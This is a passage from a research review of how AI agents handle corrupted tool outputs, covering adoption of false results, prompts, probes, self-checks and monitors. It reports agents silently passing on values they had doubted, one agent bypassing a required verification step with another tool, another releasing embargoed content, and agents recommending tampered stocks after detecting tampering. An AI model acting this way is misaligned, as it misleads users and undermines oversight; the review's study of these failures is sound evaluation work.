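The sample was also small and covered one company's models. Most of the errors came at the start of a solution, with the corrupted output coming from the agent's first tool call in 213 of the 221 trials. The results are fairly stable, though. When Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi ran the condition without a check three times on 15 problems, all three runs had the same outcome in 57 of 60 combinations of model, problem and condition.

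They also tested what an agent should do after explicitly flagging a corrupted result. Restarting the problem led to the right answer in all 81 graded attempts. Like the second look, the restart had the advantages that the problems were short and the corruption had already passed.

### Prompts for conflicts between tool and memory

Cheng and colleagues tested how two prompting methods affect disagreement between a model's answer from memory and its answer with tools. "Vigilant" prompting warns the model about possible misinformation, while "opinion-based" prompting presents a claim as someone's opinion. They also tried giving the model additional retrieved documents. The table shows the share of questions on which the two answers disagreed.

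| Model | No method | Extra documents | Vigilant prompt | Opinion-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 11.5% | 13.8% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 12.2% | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 13.6% | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 25.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 55.7% | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Groq Llama 3 8B | 83.2% | 74.3% | 81.5% | 82.2% |
| Watt 8B | 48.6% | 39.1% | 44.7% | 46.1% |

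The vigilant prompt reduced disagreement for every model, but by no more than 4.3 points. The opinion-based prompt slightly increased it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Extra documents helped more than either prompt for all seven models, which suggests that giving a model new evidence works better than warning it about the evidence it already has.

Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, because a model that always copied its tools would never disagree with them. Cheng and colleagues' example of vigilant wording tells the model to defer to the tool if the two conflict. When the tool is wrong, deferring is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues' compare instruction requires.

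They also asked models to settle the conflicts themselves. By the paper's definition, GPT-4o relied on its memory in 41.9% of the cases where only the tool was right, and on the tool in 41.7% of the cases where only its memory was right. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 were between 36% and 44%. Choosing at random would be wrong half the time, so even when these models knew about a conflict, they did only a little better than chance. However, the paper elsewhere describes the same figures as shares of all outputs, so they are only a rough guide.

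### Why the results differ

Specific instructions help. In *DRNOISE*, they recovered more than three times as many lost tasks as a general one, and the ToolMaze prompt that helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 also outlined ways to recover. But general wording can't explain why Kraishan's reminder failed, because the second look that Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi required was also general. It never mentioned that a tool's output might be false, yet it worked on every problem. The choice of model can't explain the difference either, because both studies included Claude Haiku 4.5.

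Timing is a better candidate explanation. Kraishan's instruction came at the start of a long task, and the agent had to remember it at every call while following a plan. The request for a second look came in a new message at the end, when the agent had nothing else to do and couldn't finish without responding. Kraishan similarly suggests that the 2024 disclaimer worked because the earlier models judged a single output on request, while his instruction failed because his agents had to notice the problem in the middle of a task. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies varied only when agents received the instruction.

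The evidence is more direct on whether the model can work out the answer itself, because Yang and colleagues used the same instructions for easy and hard items. The table shows adoption rates averaged over the six models.

| Item | No instruction | Compare | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that never change | 72.6% | 60.0% | 66.5% |
| Fast-changing facts | 80.3% | 76.0% | 77.6% |
| Addition | 21.6% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
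| Multiplication | 48.3% | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| Logarithms | 66.6% | 53.0% | 58.7% |
| Exponentiation | 44.7% | 42.0% | 41.3% |

The verify instruction removed almost two thirds of the adopted errors in addition, but only about an eighth of those in logarithms. Comparing with memory helped about three times as much for facts that never change as for facts that change quickly. These differences suggest that an instruction to check helps more when the model can calculate or recall the correct answer itself. That also fits the perfect scores on simple mathematics problems and the failure of the honesty clause on truncated files, where a model could not calculate the missing rows. But this ability isn't enough on its own, since agents given either instruction still adopted about a third of the altered multiplications.

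Differences in measurement account for some of the remaining disagreement. Kraishan judged detection by what the agent said, while Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi counted correct answers, so an agent that recalculated a suspicious number without mentioning it would fail the first test and pass the second. But measurement can't explain everything, because Kaynar and colleagues also graded final answers, and their clause still made no difference when data was truncated.

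For data of that kind, changing the tool output may matter more than changing the instruction. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared 40 tool outputs that omitted their own limits with 40 versions that stated them. In one example, a search tool returned a message that it had found 20 documents from 1920, and the user asked how many documents from that year the archive held. Agents made far fewer excessive claims when the output stated its limits, except in one group of cases about where information came from. Separate models also judged whether the tool output supported each answer, and they reversed their judgement in most cases when the missing information was added.

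## Why do agents pass on outputs that they have themselves questioned?

Agents sometimes write that a tool output looks wrong, work out the right value, and then give the user the wrong one without a warning. They may do this because they trust the tool more than their own reasoning, because the task puts pressure on them to give some answer, or because their training has rewarded them for relying on tools. There is moderate evidence for the first two explanations, though each explains only some of the cases. The evidence on training is thin.

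### Doubts in the reasoning, silence in the answer

Yang and colleagues examined runs in which six models had adopted a plausible corrupted output. A judge model read the reasoning attached to the final answer, but not the answer itself, and recorded whether the reasoning questioned a tool output and whether it mentioned the correct value. The table shows the percentage of readable cases in which the reasoning did each.

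| Model | Conflict: search | Conflict: code | Correct value: search | Correct value: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 49.9 | 87.9 | 17.6 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 59.3 | 96.0 | 28.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.4 | 13.8 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.6 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.8 | Too few | 7.0 | Too few |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.1 | Too few | 19.0 | Too few |

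The Qwen figures are the most informative because those models supply their full reasoning. GPT and Gemini supply only summaries, and often no summary at all. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a readable summary in 43 of its 519 search runs and 3 of its 214 code runs. The GPT figures could be low because these models had fewer doubts or because the summaries left the doubts out.

The table covers only runs in which the agent adopted the altered output, so it doesn't show how often doubt leads an agent to reject one. But agents often passed on outputs they had questioned. In 900 code runs per model with the milder corruption, the smaller Qwen model questioned the output and still gave the altered number in 312 runs (35%), and the larger model did so in 166 (18%).

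These counts may be somewhat too high because the judge also counted complaints about formatting or rounding as conflicts. When three people labelled 403 of the Qwen search traces, their majority rejected about one in six of the conflicts the judge had reported. Nobody checked the code labels this way. Mentioning the correct value also doesn't mean the model believed it, because a model may write down the right product and then decide it has made a mistake.

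Across all 14 models and all types of corruption in search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted corrupted content included a warning. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search runs where it adopted corrupted content. Without Muse Glimmer, the overall rate falls to 1.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash warned in about 10% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 7%. No prompt in this part of the experiment asked for disclosure, so Muse Glimmer's record shows that an agent can adopt an output and still disclose its doubts without being asked.

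### What probes can and cannot show

Yang and colleagues also used linear probes to look for signs of corruption inside three models. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. It calculates a score w · h + b from the activations h, with the weights w and the constant b chosen to separate two labelled groups. They trained the probes to separate correct from altered code executor outputs, using activations from just after the agent had read the first output.

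The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen altered output higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes reached 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma 4 31B.

The result doesn't establish that the models detect wrong outputs, because a probe will use any difference that matches the experimenters' labels, including superficial ones. The experimenters had reversed the sign of half the altered outputs. In three of the six types of problem (remainders, logarithms and powers), every correct answer was positive, so a minus sign showed that the output had been altered. A probe could identify about a quarter of the altered outputs from that cue alone, even if the model had not compared the output with the right answer.

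Even if the activations reflect such a comparison, the model may not use it when it writes its answer. Adding the average difference between the two groups to the activations generally lowered adoption, which suggests that the signal has some influence. However, accuracy improved little. The probes also covered only arithmetic. The evidence would be more convincing if a probe trained on one kind of corruption also recognised another, such as a false search result.

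### Recovering without noticing, and noticing without recovering

An agent can also reach the right answer without mentioning that a tool output was wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (ICML 2026) started from runs in which agents had correctly answered HotpotQA questions. 3,175 times, across three models and six kinds of alteration, the experimenters replaced one tool output on which the answer depended, then let the agent continue with accurate tools.

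The agents still answered correctly in 87.5% of the runs that the study judged. In 54.8%, they answered correctly without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both figures are shares of the same runs, nearly two thirds of the correct answers came without acknowledgement. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but they usually missed evidence that was fluent but wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 71–78%.

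These rates are much better than those in Yang's search task, but the agents had an easier job. They had already solved each question once, and every later tool call returned accurate evidence. Many may have recovered by chance as they kept searching. A silent recovery does no harm to that one answer, but nobody learns that the tool is faulty.

In Kraishan's trials, noticing a fault was only weakly linked to recovering from it, and the link disappeared when all faults were considered together. This was because agents nearly always noticed a missing tool but recovered from it least often, while they often missed silent corruption, which did little damage to the final state.

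Among trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed the fault had 1.51 times the odds of recovering as agents that didn't. If agents that didn't notice recovered half the time, agents that did would recover about 60% of the time. When Kraishan also controlled for which language model the agent used, the odds ratio fell to 1.29, or about 56% in the same example, and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the link therefore comes from some models being better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

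### Does the tool carry special authority?

An agent that doubts a calculator may have a good reason to use its result anyway. Suppose the agent's own calculation is right with probability p, and the tool is wrong with probability e. If the two disagree and exactly one of them is right, the probability that the tool is at fault is

P(tool wrong | conflict) = ep / (ep + (1 − e)(1 − p))

Qwen3-235B solved 91.1% of the arithmetic problems without a tool when it could think first. If code executors generally fail 1% of the time, the executor would be wrong in only about 9% of the cases where its answer differs from the model's. The model should favour its own answer only if executors generally fail more than about 9% of the time, which few real ones do.

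This argument fits some of the results. Qwen3-235B never adopted an altered result for addition, which it could do reliably itself, but it adopted 45.3% of the altered results for powers. Other results don't fit at all. GPT-5.4 mini adopted 98.7% of the altered results for logarithms that it had answered correctly without the tool. The argument also doesn't justify staying silent, since an agent can favour the tool's answer and still mention the disagreement.

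The strongest sign that the source matters comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that models adopted altered calculations 1.8% of the time when they came from the user and 40.2% of the time when they came from the code executor. On problems that the models could solve themselves, the rates were 0.2% and 39.4%. When the number was correct, the models did 3.2 percentage points worse if it came from the user than if it came from the executor, apparently because they worked out the answer themselves instead of copying the user's.

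But the two versions also differed in tool access and instructions. A cleaner test would keep the executor available and change only the source of the number.

The effect also doesn't extend to other tools. In search, models adopted false content about as often from the user as from the tool, and the same was true of sub-agent reports (36.7% from the user and 39.0% from the tool). But individual models differed in search. Gemma 4 31B adopted false content more often from the user (83.7%) than from the tool (66.0%), while GPT-OSS-20B adopted it more often from the tool (81.4%) than from the user (74.5%).

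Evidence from another kind of task also counts against the idea that agents generally treat tools as authoritative. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading advice into 197 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. In some runs, the user suggested an inappropriate function. In others, a tool output included a note stating a policy that contradicted what the user wanted. The 11 models called the suggested function in 36.3% of runs when the user sounded confident, 27.7% when the user sounded unsure, and 27.8% when the note came from a tool.

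The tool figure is probably too low. The note appeared only if the agent successfully called the affected function, and the published counts seem to include runs without such a call. The experimenters also put the notes only into turns that involved changing data, whereas the user's suggestions covered other turns as well. Following advice about what to do next is also different from accepting a false fact. The study doesn't support the idea that agents trust tools more than users, but it can't rule it out either.

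Agents sometimes followed the advice and still completed the task. They called the suggested function in 14.5% of cases where they succeeded both with and without the note, compared with 57.1% of cases where they succeeded without the note but failed with it. A benchmark that scores only the final state would miss the unnecessary calls in the first group.

Some agents accept a tool's output without looking for a reason to doubt it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, which classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents had to sort research papers into 40 subjects using the citations between them. They could ask the network for a subject label and, in a separate call, for an anomaly score. The agents were told in the tool's description that a higher score meant the network was more likely to be wrong.

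An agent based on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases, depending on how similar a paper's neighbours were. It could make up to six calls, but in 83% of cases it made exactly one, taking the label without looking at the score. The more capable versions deferred more, as the 3B version agreed with the network almost as often as the 7B version, while the 1.5B version did so about 60% of the time.

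Deferring was usually the better choice, though. The network classified between 30% and 71% of papers correctly, while the 7B agent managed 16% to 42% without the network. Wang and Vemuri estimate that deferring lowered the 7B agent's accuracy by 12 to 22 points compared with an ideal chooser that always picked the best of several methods. One of those methods, looking up the subjects of neighbouring papers, was not available to the agent that had the network, so the agent couldn't have avoided all of that loss. The prompt also told the agent to consult tools before answering.

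Two other models deferred much less than Qwen when Wang and Vemuri tested all three with English instructions. Mistral-7B agreed with the network in 53% of cases and OLMo-2-7B in 60%, against 98% for Qwen. Deferring less did not make them better at judging when to trust the network. Mistral was right in 32% of cases and OLMo in 36%, while the network was right in 49%.

A tool call can also change an agent's answer. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, compared the answers agents would give just before and just after a tool call. In 309 cases the agent was right before the call and the tool output was wrong, and in 43 of these (13.9%) the agent's answer became wrong. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that this kind of harm is concentrated in cases where the model already had better support for its own answer than the tool was likely to provide. The same tendency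 to revise helps when a model's first answer is weak.

### Agents that keep their own hypothesis

In scientific tasks, agents often stick to their conclusions when a tool contradicts them, so too much trust in tools does not fully explain their behavior. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out which ions are in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, each in two agent programs.

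To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a run as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and link the steps that depended on one another. A result with no link to any later reasoning would count as ignored evidence. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that Claude labelled 619 tasks this way.

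| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent gathers evidence and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| Agent states a hypothesis that it never tests | 53% |
| Agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| Agent revises a belief because evidence refutes it | 26% |
| Agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures are weaker evidence against the agents than they seem. According to Science News, a run counted toward the 68% if the agent ignored even one piece of evidence. The share was highest, at 82%, in tasks that only required following a procedure, where many intermediate results may need no comment. It was 60% in tasks that depended on hypotheses. The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and nothing refuted it. The labels also depend on what the agent wrote, so an agent that changed course without explaining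 why would appear not to have updated.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports a similar gap. An agent that could plan freely went from hypotheses to tests and evidence, then moved on to more hypotheses or tests without ever stating a belief and updating it on the evidence. It stated and updated beliefs only when a protocol required it to record them.

### Pressure to give an answer

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, provide the best test of whether agents give unsupported answers because the task demands an answer. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data that lacked the evidence for the right answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different option. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and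 GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote code to analyse the data and had to state whether the data supported their answer.

For one question, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, but Zhang and Li had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark marked the answer correct.

With the evidence removed, the Claude agents stated in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question. In 84% of those runs, they still gave the original answer. Zhang and Li then gave the agents the option to answer that the data were insufficient. This more than halved the credit the agents earned for the original answer when the evidence was missing, and left their accuracy on intact data unchanged. Much of the agents' failure to act on what they had noticed here therefore came from lacking an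 acceptable way to decline. The extra option may also have led the agents to suspect that the data were inadequate, so the result doesn't completely isolate the effect of pressure to answer.

The option didn't help when the evidence was reversed, because the reversed data did support an answer. The Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict. A scientist might reasonably distrust a file that contradicts well-established biology, but would be expected to say so.

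Prior knowledge explains much of this resistance. In ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without any data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with intact data barely changed. With the codes, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently analyse the altered data before the names were replaced, but familiar names led them to give the answer they already knew.

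In some runs, Qwen models wrote down the correct result of a calculation and then submitted the altered one. Trust in the executor explains these runs better than pressure to answer does. Yang's code prompt required a final number, but the correct number would have satisfied it equally well, so pressure to answer can't explain why the models submitted the altered one.

### Training

Training plausibly teaches agents to rely on tools, because developers train models on successful tool use, and tools in successful runs are usually right. But none of these studies examined how the commercial models were trained, so the evidence comes from small experiments on open-weight models.

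Yang and colleagues trained three models on 194 successful search runs with correct tool outputs. Adoption of false outputs then rose by 12.1 points in GPT-OSS-20B, fell by 6.1 in Gemma 4 31B and showed no clear change in Qwen3-30B. It should have risen in all three if such examples alone taught models to rely on tools. Adding 64 runs in which an agent had resisted a false output did not reliably reduce adoption. Rewarding correct answers, whether the tool was right or wrong, changed adoption by less than three points in each model, which is within the margin of error.

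All three models adopted the false output less often after training on pairs of responses in which the one that resisted it was marked as better, but the drop was less than five points. This training was brief and came after extensive earlier training, so we can infer little from it about the effects of the earlier training.

Scoring methods could also discourage agents from acting on their doubts. Zhang and Li compared runs that followed reversed evidence with runs that ignored it. The benchmark still used the original answer key and favoured the runs that ignored the new evidence nearly nine times in ten. Judge models that could read a condensed record of the analysis did much the same until Zhang and Li told them to grade whether the answer followed from the data. A developer who used such scores as a training reward would teach agents to give the expected answer whatever the evidence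 showed. Whether any developer has done so is unknown.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that developers will have to train the reasoning itself, because changing the agent program around the model made little difference. In their statistical model, the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in task success and the agent program for 1.5%. These figures don't measure how agents used evidence, and the study compared only two programs. Their argument is better supported by an experiment that gave agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs. In three areas (working out molecular structures from spectra, identifying ions and planning chemical syntheses), agents did better only when they received almost the whole solution.

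## Why is a model's own check of its evidence unreliable?

A model that checks its own evidence usually rereads the same tool outputs and relies on the same memory, so whatever misled it the first time can mislead it again. Some errors also leave no inconsistency to find, because the remaining data agree with each other. When a check flags an error, it is often a false alarm, since most tool outputs in ordinary use are correct.

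### Checking a recommendation against altered data

*Sell Me This Stock* (ICML 2026) tested self-verification on corrupted financial data. Agents advised ten investors over 23 turns each, following conversations from an existing dataset. Each conversation ran twice, once with correct tool outputs and once with altered ones. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study that covered seven models instead of eight, describes the design in detail.

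In each turn, the agent could call tools that returned market data, news and the investor's profile. It then recommended three to five stocks from a list of ten, each with a risk score from 1 (safest) to 5 (most speculative). The experimenters replaced every score r with 6 − r, which made the safest stocks look the riskiest and vice versa. They also adjusted the other figures to match, put three false headlines at the top of the news, and added a high-risk fund displayed as safe.

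| Stock | Risk score | Volatility | Largest fall | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble, original | 1 | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Procter & Gamble, altered | 5 | 24% | 16% | 3% |
| Tesla, original | 5 | 55% | 40% | 18% |
| Tesla, altered | 1 | 17% | 12% | 27% |

An agent checking whether Tesla suits a cautious investor finds a low risk score, lower volatility than Procter & Gamble's, and a headline calling the stock "low-risk defensive". The evidence agrees because the experimenters altered all of it. According to *Sell Me This Stock*, self-verification prompts failed for this reason.

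With altered data, the eight models recommended at least one stock above the investor's stated risk limit in 65% to 99% of turns. These figures overstate the effect of the alteration, because the seven models in the earlier version did the same in 46% to 78% of turns with correct data. Half of the investors stated a low tolerance for risk, and only four of the ten stocks were safe enough for them, so any list of five stocks exceeded their limit. The alteration had a real but smaller effect on how far the riskiest recommended stock exceeded the limit, which Wu and colleagues also measured. This excess rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.48 points on the risk scale, depending on the model.

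Agents rarely noticed the alteration without being prompted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spotted the inverted scores in about 5 of 230 turns, but still relied on them. It also described risky stocks in reassuring language more often than Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model (69% versus 14%). The usual quality score, which measures how well recommendations match an expert ranking, hardly changed, so a developer monitoring only that score would have missed the problem.

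In another test, the experimenters altered only the headlines and left the numbers correct, so the agent could have found the conflict in its context. Claude Sonnet's recommendations differed from those in the clean run by 0.176, on a scale where 0 means identical lists. But two clean runs of the models reached through commercial services already differed by 0.174 to 0.230, so this measure gives no clear evidence that the headlines alone misled the agent.

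### Detection without repair

*Sell Me This Stock* also tested checking the data against the model's own knowledge. For example, a model that knows Tesla is riskier than Procter & Gamble has good reason to doubt a list that ranks them the other way round. On one frontier model, this check flagged the altered data in 99% to 100% of turns. Yet according to the paper, the agent "identifies the tampering and recommends it anyway", and its recommendations were no more suitable overall.

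With the cross-check, agents detected altered data at a high rate, at least for these well-known companies, but the paper concludes that they keep basing their decisions on the tool outputs even after a warning. Their instructions may have contributed, since in the earlier version the prompt required at least one tool call and told agents to analyse the market data before recommending anything. The high detection rate also covers only altered data, and it would be less impressive if the same check often objected to correct data.

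The researchers also looked for signs of detection inside Gemma 3 12B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into separate features, to compare its responses to inverted data and randomly shuffled data. The two changed its activity in different ways, which the researchers take as evidence that the model distinguishes manipulation from other changes. But inverted data, unlike shuffled data, form an orderly pattern, so the network may have responded to the pattern without detecting that the data were false. Directly changing the activations recovered less than 6% of the lost safety.

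### When the model knows no better

The cross-check had a chance of working because the model knew the companies. In Yang and colleagues' search task, 147 of the 418 questions were about facts that never change, 127 about facts that change slowly and 144 about facts that change fast. Agents adopted plausible false answers more often when the facts were less stable. They also adopted false claims more often about papers published after their training data ended than about earlier papers.

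The override rate was almost the same for stable and fast-changing facts, so adoption probably rose mainly because the models knew fewer of the fast-changing answers.

The averages for the search task give a rough idea of how much knowledge helps. Let k be the share of questions a model can answer from memory, O the adoption rate on those questions and U the rate on the rest. The overall adoption rate A is then

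A = kO + (1 − k)U

The 14 models averaged 54.7% accuracy without the tool, an override rate of 56.4% and an adoption rate of 68.0%. Using the accuracy figure for k gives

U ≈ (0.680 − 0.547 × 0.564) / 0.453 ≈ 0.82

Agents adopted roughly 82% of the false answers when they didn't know the right one and 56% when they did. This estimate assumes they saw the false answer equally often in both cases. Knowing the right answer helped, but it was far from a reliable defence.

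Memory can even support an outdated answer. If search results wrongly named Olaf Scholz as the German chancellor, a model trained before the change of government would remember the same name and become more confident in the wrong answer. If the results were correct, comparing them with its memory would make the model doubt them.

### Incomplete data with no visible fault

Suppose a warehouse ships an order in three boxes of 12 units each, but the tool lists only two of the boxes. The output is identical to a correct output for an order of 24 units in two boxes. A model that checks only this output must give the same verdict in both cases, however capable it is, so it will either miss the error or reject the correct output.

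The agent that added up half of a revenue table could not tell from the rows it read that others were missing, and a second model reading the same rows could not have told either. Kaynar and colleagues make a similar point about agents that reflect on their failures. An explicit error gives the agent a message to reflect on, but a truncated result does not.

Model judges are also limited by the evidence they receive. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a judge misses defects when the evidence for them lies outside its input. A second model can interpret the evidence differently, but it can't recover data that neither model received.

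### Checks that test the wrong thing

A check can also give a correct result but test the wrong thing. For example, the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied compared two stated answers with each other instead of with the correct sum.

Agents have many more ways to choose the wrong comparison. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they have good reason not to act. In one task, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The agent has to confirm the draft's status in the file and in a separate registry. The file's metadata gives the version as 2024, but the registry gives 2025. Checking only the metadata would show how someone labelled the file but not which version was approved. The agent should report the conflict and either decline to write the briefing or ask the user what to do.

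The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in the first and wrong to act in the second. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first and explicitly declines or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

The 17 models averaged 45.7% across all types of task, about 56% on tasks in which a tool failed, and only 28% on conflicting evidence, the hardest type. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on conflicting evidence, 40.0%. Ordinary difficulty with the tasks explains little of these low scores, because the models were 43 percentage points more successful at acting when they should than at holding back when they should. Individual models' scores are imprecise because each model attempted every task once and each type had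 only 30 to 39 pairs.

In some tasks, only a tool output revealed the reason not to act. When agents wrongly acted on these tasks, they had already received that output in 74% of cases. Those failures weren't caused by missing evidence, though the agents may not have recognised the problem. In one case, GPT-5.4 repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 used an alternative tool to bypass a verification step that the task required.

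A model may also miss problems because it checks a conversation one turn at a time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model judge that monitored an ordering agent for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. In one batch of conversations, the judge caught two of the nine kinds of problem that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100 rounds, it flagged no turns as failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. The judge missed more of the problems that stretched across turns. These were faults in the agent's service in general, so the figures don't measure how often a judge misses a wrong tool output. But they show that a conversation can have a problem even when the judge passes every turn.

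### Surprise and confidence as warning signals

A program can also look for trouble in the probabilities that a model assigns to text, without asking the model for a verdict. Xu and colleagues measured how surprising a tool output was to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. For an output x that is |x| tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), the average surprise is

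S_k(x) = −(1/|x|) log P(x | c_k)

c₀ contains only the description of the tool's format, while c₁ also contains the conversation and all earlier tool outputs. The difference G = S₁ − S₀ measures how much the context changes the surprise. Context normally makes a correct output easier to predict, and G was negative for all 53 correct outputs. A value that conflicts with the context should raise G.

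The experimenters altered one order lookup in three ways. The table shows how often G rose and how often the model's most likely next action changed. The last column excludes cases in which the model was already almost certain what to do after the correct output.

| Alteration | G rose | Most likely action changed |
|---|---|---|
| Error message in place of the output | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| Wrong payment identifier | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |
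| Wrong order status | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |

G rose for the wrong payment identifier in 30 of the 31 cases where the true one appeared word for word earlier in the context. It rose in none of the six cases where the agent hadn't yet looked up the user's details. The measure therefore seems to work much like a search for mismatched text. A wrong order status was harder to detect because finding the conflict often meant applying the shop's rules about what each status permits. G rose in about half of these cases.

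Yet the wrong status could push the agent toward harmful actions. From the altered lookup onward, it changed the agent's most likely action in 15 cases. In nine of these, the new action would modify the shop's records, and in none would it read the data again. After an error message, by contrast, the new action would read the data again in 16 of the 28 cases where the most likely action changed.

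Xu and colleagues also measured how uncertain the model was about its next action:

H(π) = −Σ π_j log π_j

where π_j is the probability of action j. With 17 possible actions, H can range from 0 (complete certainty) to log 17, or about 2.83. Its median after correct outputs was about 0.005. After a wrong payment identifier, the model remained just as certain in nearly every case. A wrong status sometimes raised its uncertainty sharply, but this effect disappeared within a step. Confidence of this kind depends on how obvious the next step looks given the data, so false data that point to an obvious step leave it intact.

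The experiment used one model, one type of shop and one tool call. It replayed a fixed series of actions, so it shows the model's immediate reaction but not whether the task would have failed. A larger model might connect the status with the shop's rules more reliably. The model's success with error messages doesn't show that it would notice truncated data, because the experimenters replaced the whole output with a visible error.

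### Self-correction and outside feedback

Researchers doubted self-checking before they began to corrupt tool outputs. Methods such as Reflexion and Self-Refine ask a model to criticise its earlier output and improve it. According to Kaynar and colleagues, work by Huang and colleagues, first published in 2023, found that this often makes outputs worse when the model has no outside evidence. The usual remedy is to supply such evidence. CRITIC, a 2023 method, has the model check its answer with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter before revising it.

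When an agent's tools are unreliable, checking their output against outside evidence can run into the same problem, because that evidence also comes from a tool. A second tool call helps only if the same fault does not affect it. That condition held in the mathematical study by Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, but not in Yang's search task.

Recent studies suggest that self-correction fails only in some cases. In that mathematical study, requiring models to take a second look worked even though the prompt supplied no new facts, but the models could work out the answers themselves. Reflection is less promising when they can't. Kaynar and colleagues cite *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which found that agents using Reflexion were less robust than simpler agents when experimenters both altered the tasks and introduced tool faults.

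### False alarms

A check must also avoid rejecting correct outputs. In an early version of a monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues, a stronger model read an agent's work and judged whether the final answer was fabricated. It vetoed 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. The other 33 were neither, perhaps because they reported a failure and gave no result. Kaynar and colleagues attribute the poor performance to asking the model to judge correctness that it had no way to verify, and they later moved most of the final check into ordinary code.

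The monitor was still better than guessing. In runs without a monitor, agents gave about 2.6 correct answers for every fabricated one. If the early monitor received a similar mix, it was about three times as likely to veto a fabricated answer as a correct one. It still rejected nearly as many correct answers as fabricated ones, because correct answers were much more common.

The same problem becomes severe when errors are rare. Let π be the share of tool outputs that are wrong, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Among all outputs, a share πh is wrong and flagged, while a share (1 − π)f is correct and flagged. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

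πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

For example, Kraishan measured rates of h = 0.588 for silent errors and f = 0.268 for calls that had succeeded.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 69% |

If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the agent flags about 12 of them and misses the other eight. It also flags about 263 correct outputs. If 200 of 1,000 are wrong, about one in three of the outputs it flags is wrong.

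These figures are not a forecast for any real system, because they assume that both rates stay the same outside Kraishan's 24 tasks, regardless of how common errors are. An agent that often encounters faulty tools might become more suspicious, which would change both rates. The detection rate is also uncertain. Both rates describe how agents reacted during a task, usually without an instruction to check. A dedicated check could do better, as did the second look in the mathematical study, which raised very few false alarms.

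Better detection alone would help little. If 2% of outputs were wrong and the false-alarm rate stayed at 26.8%, even a check that caught every error would be right in only 7% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be true at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.2%.

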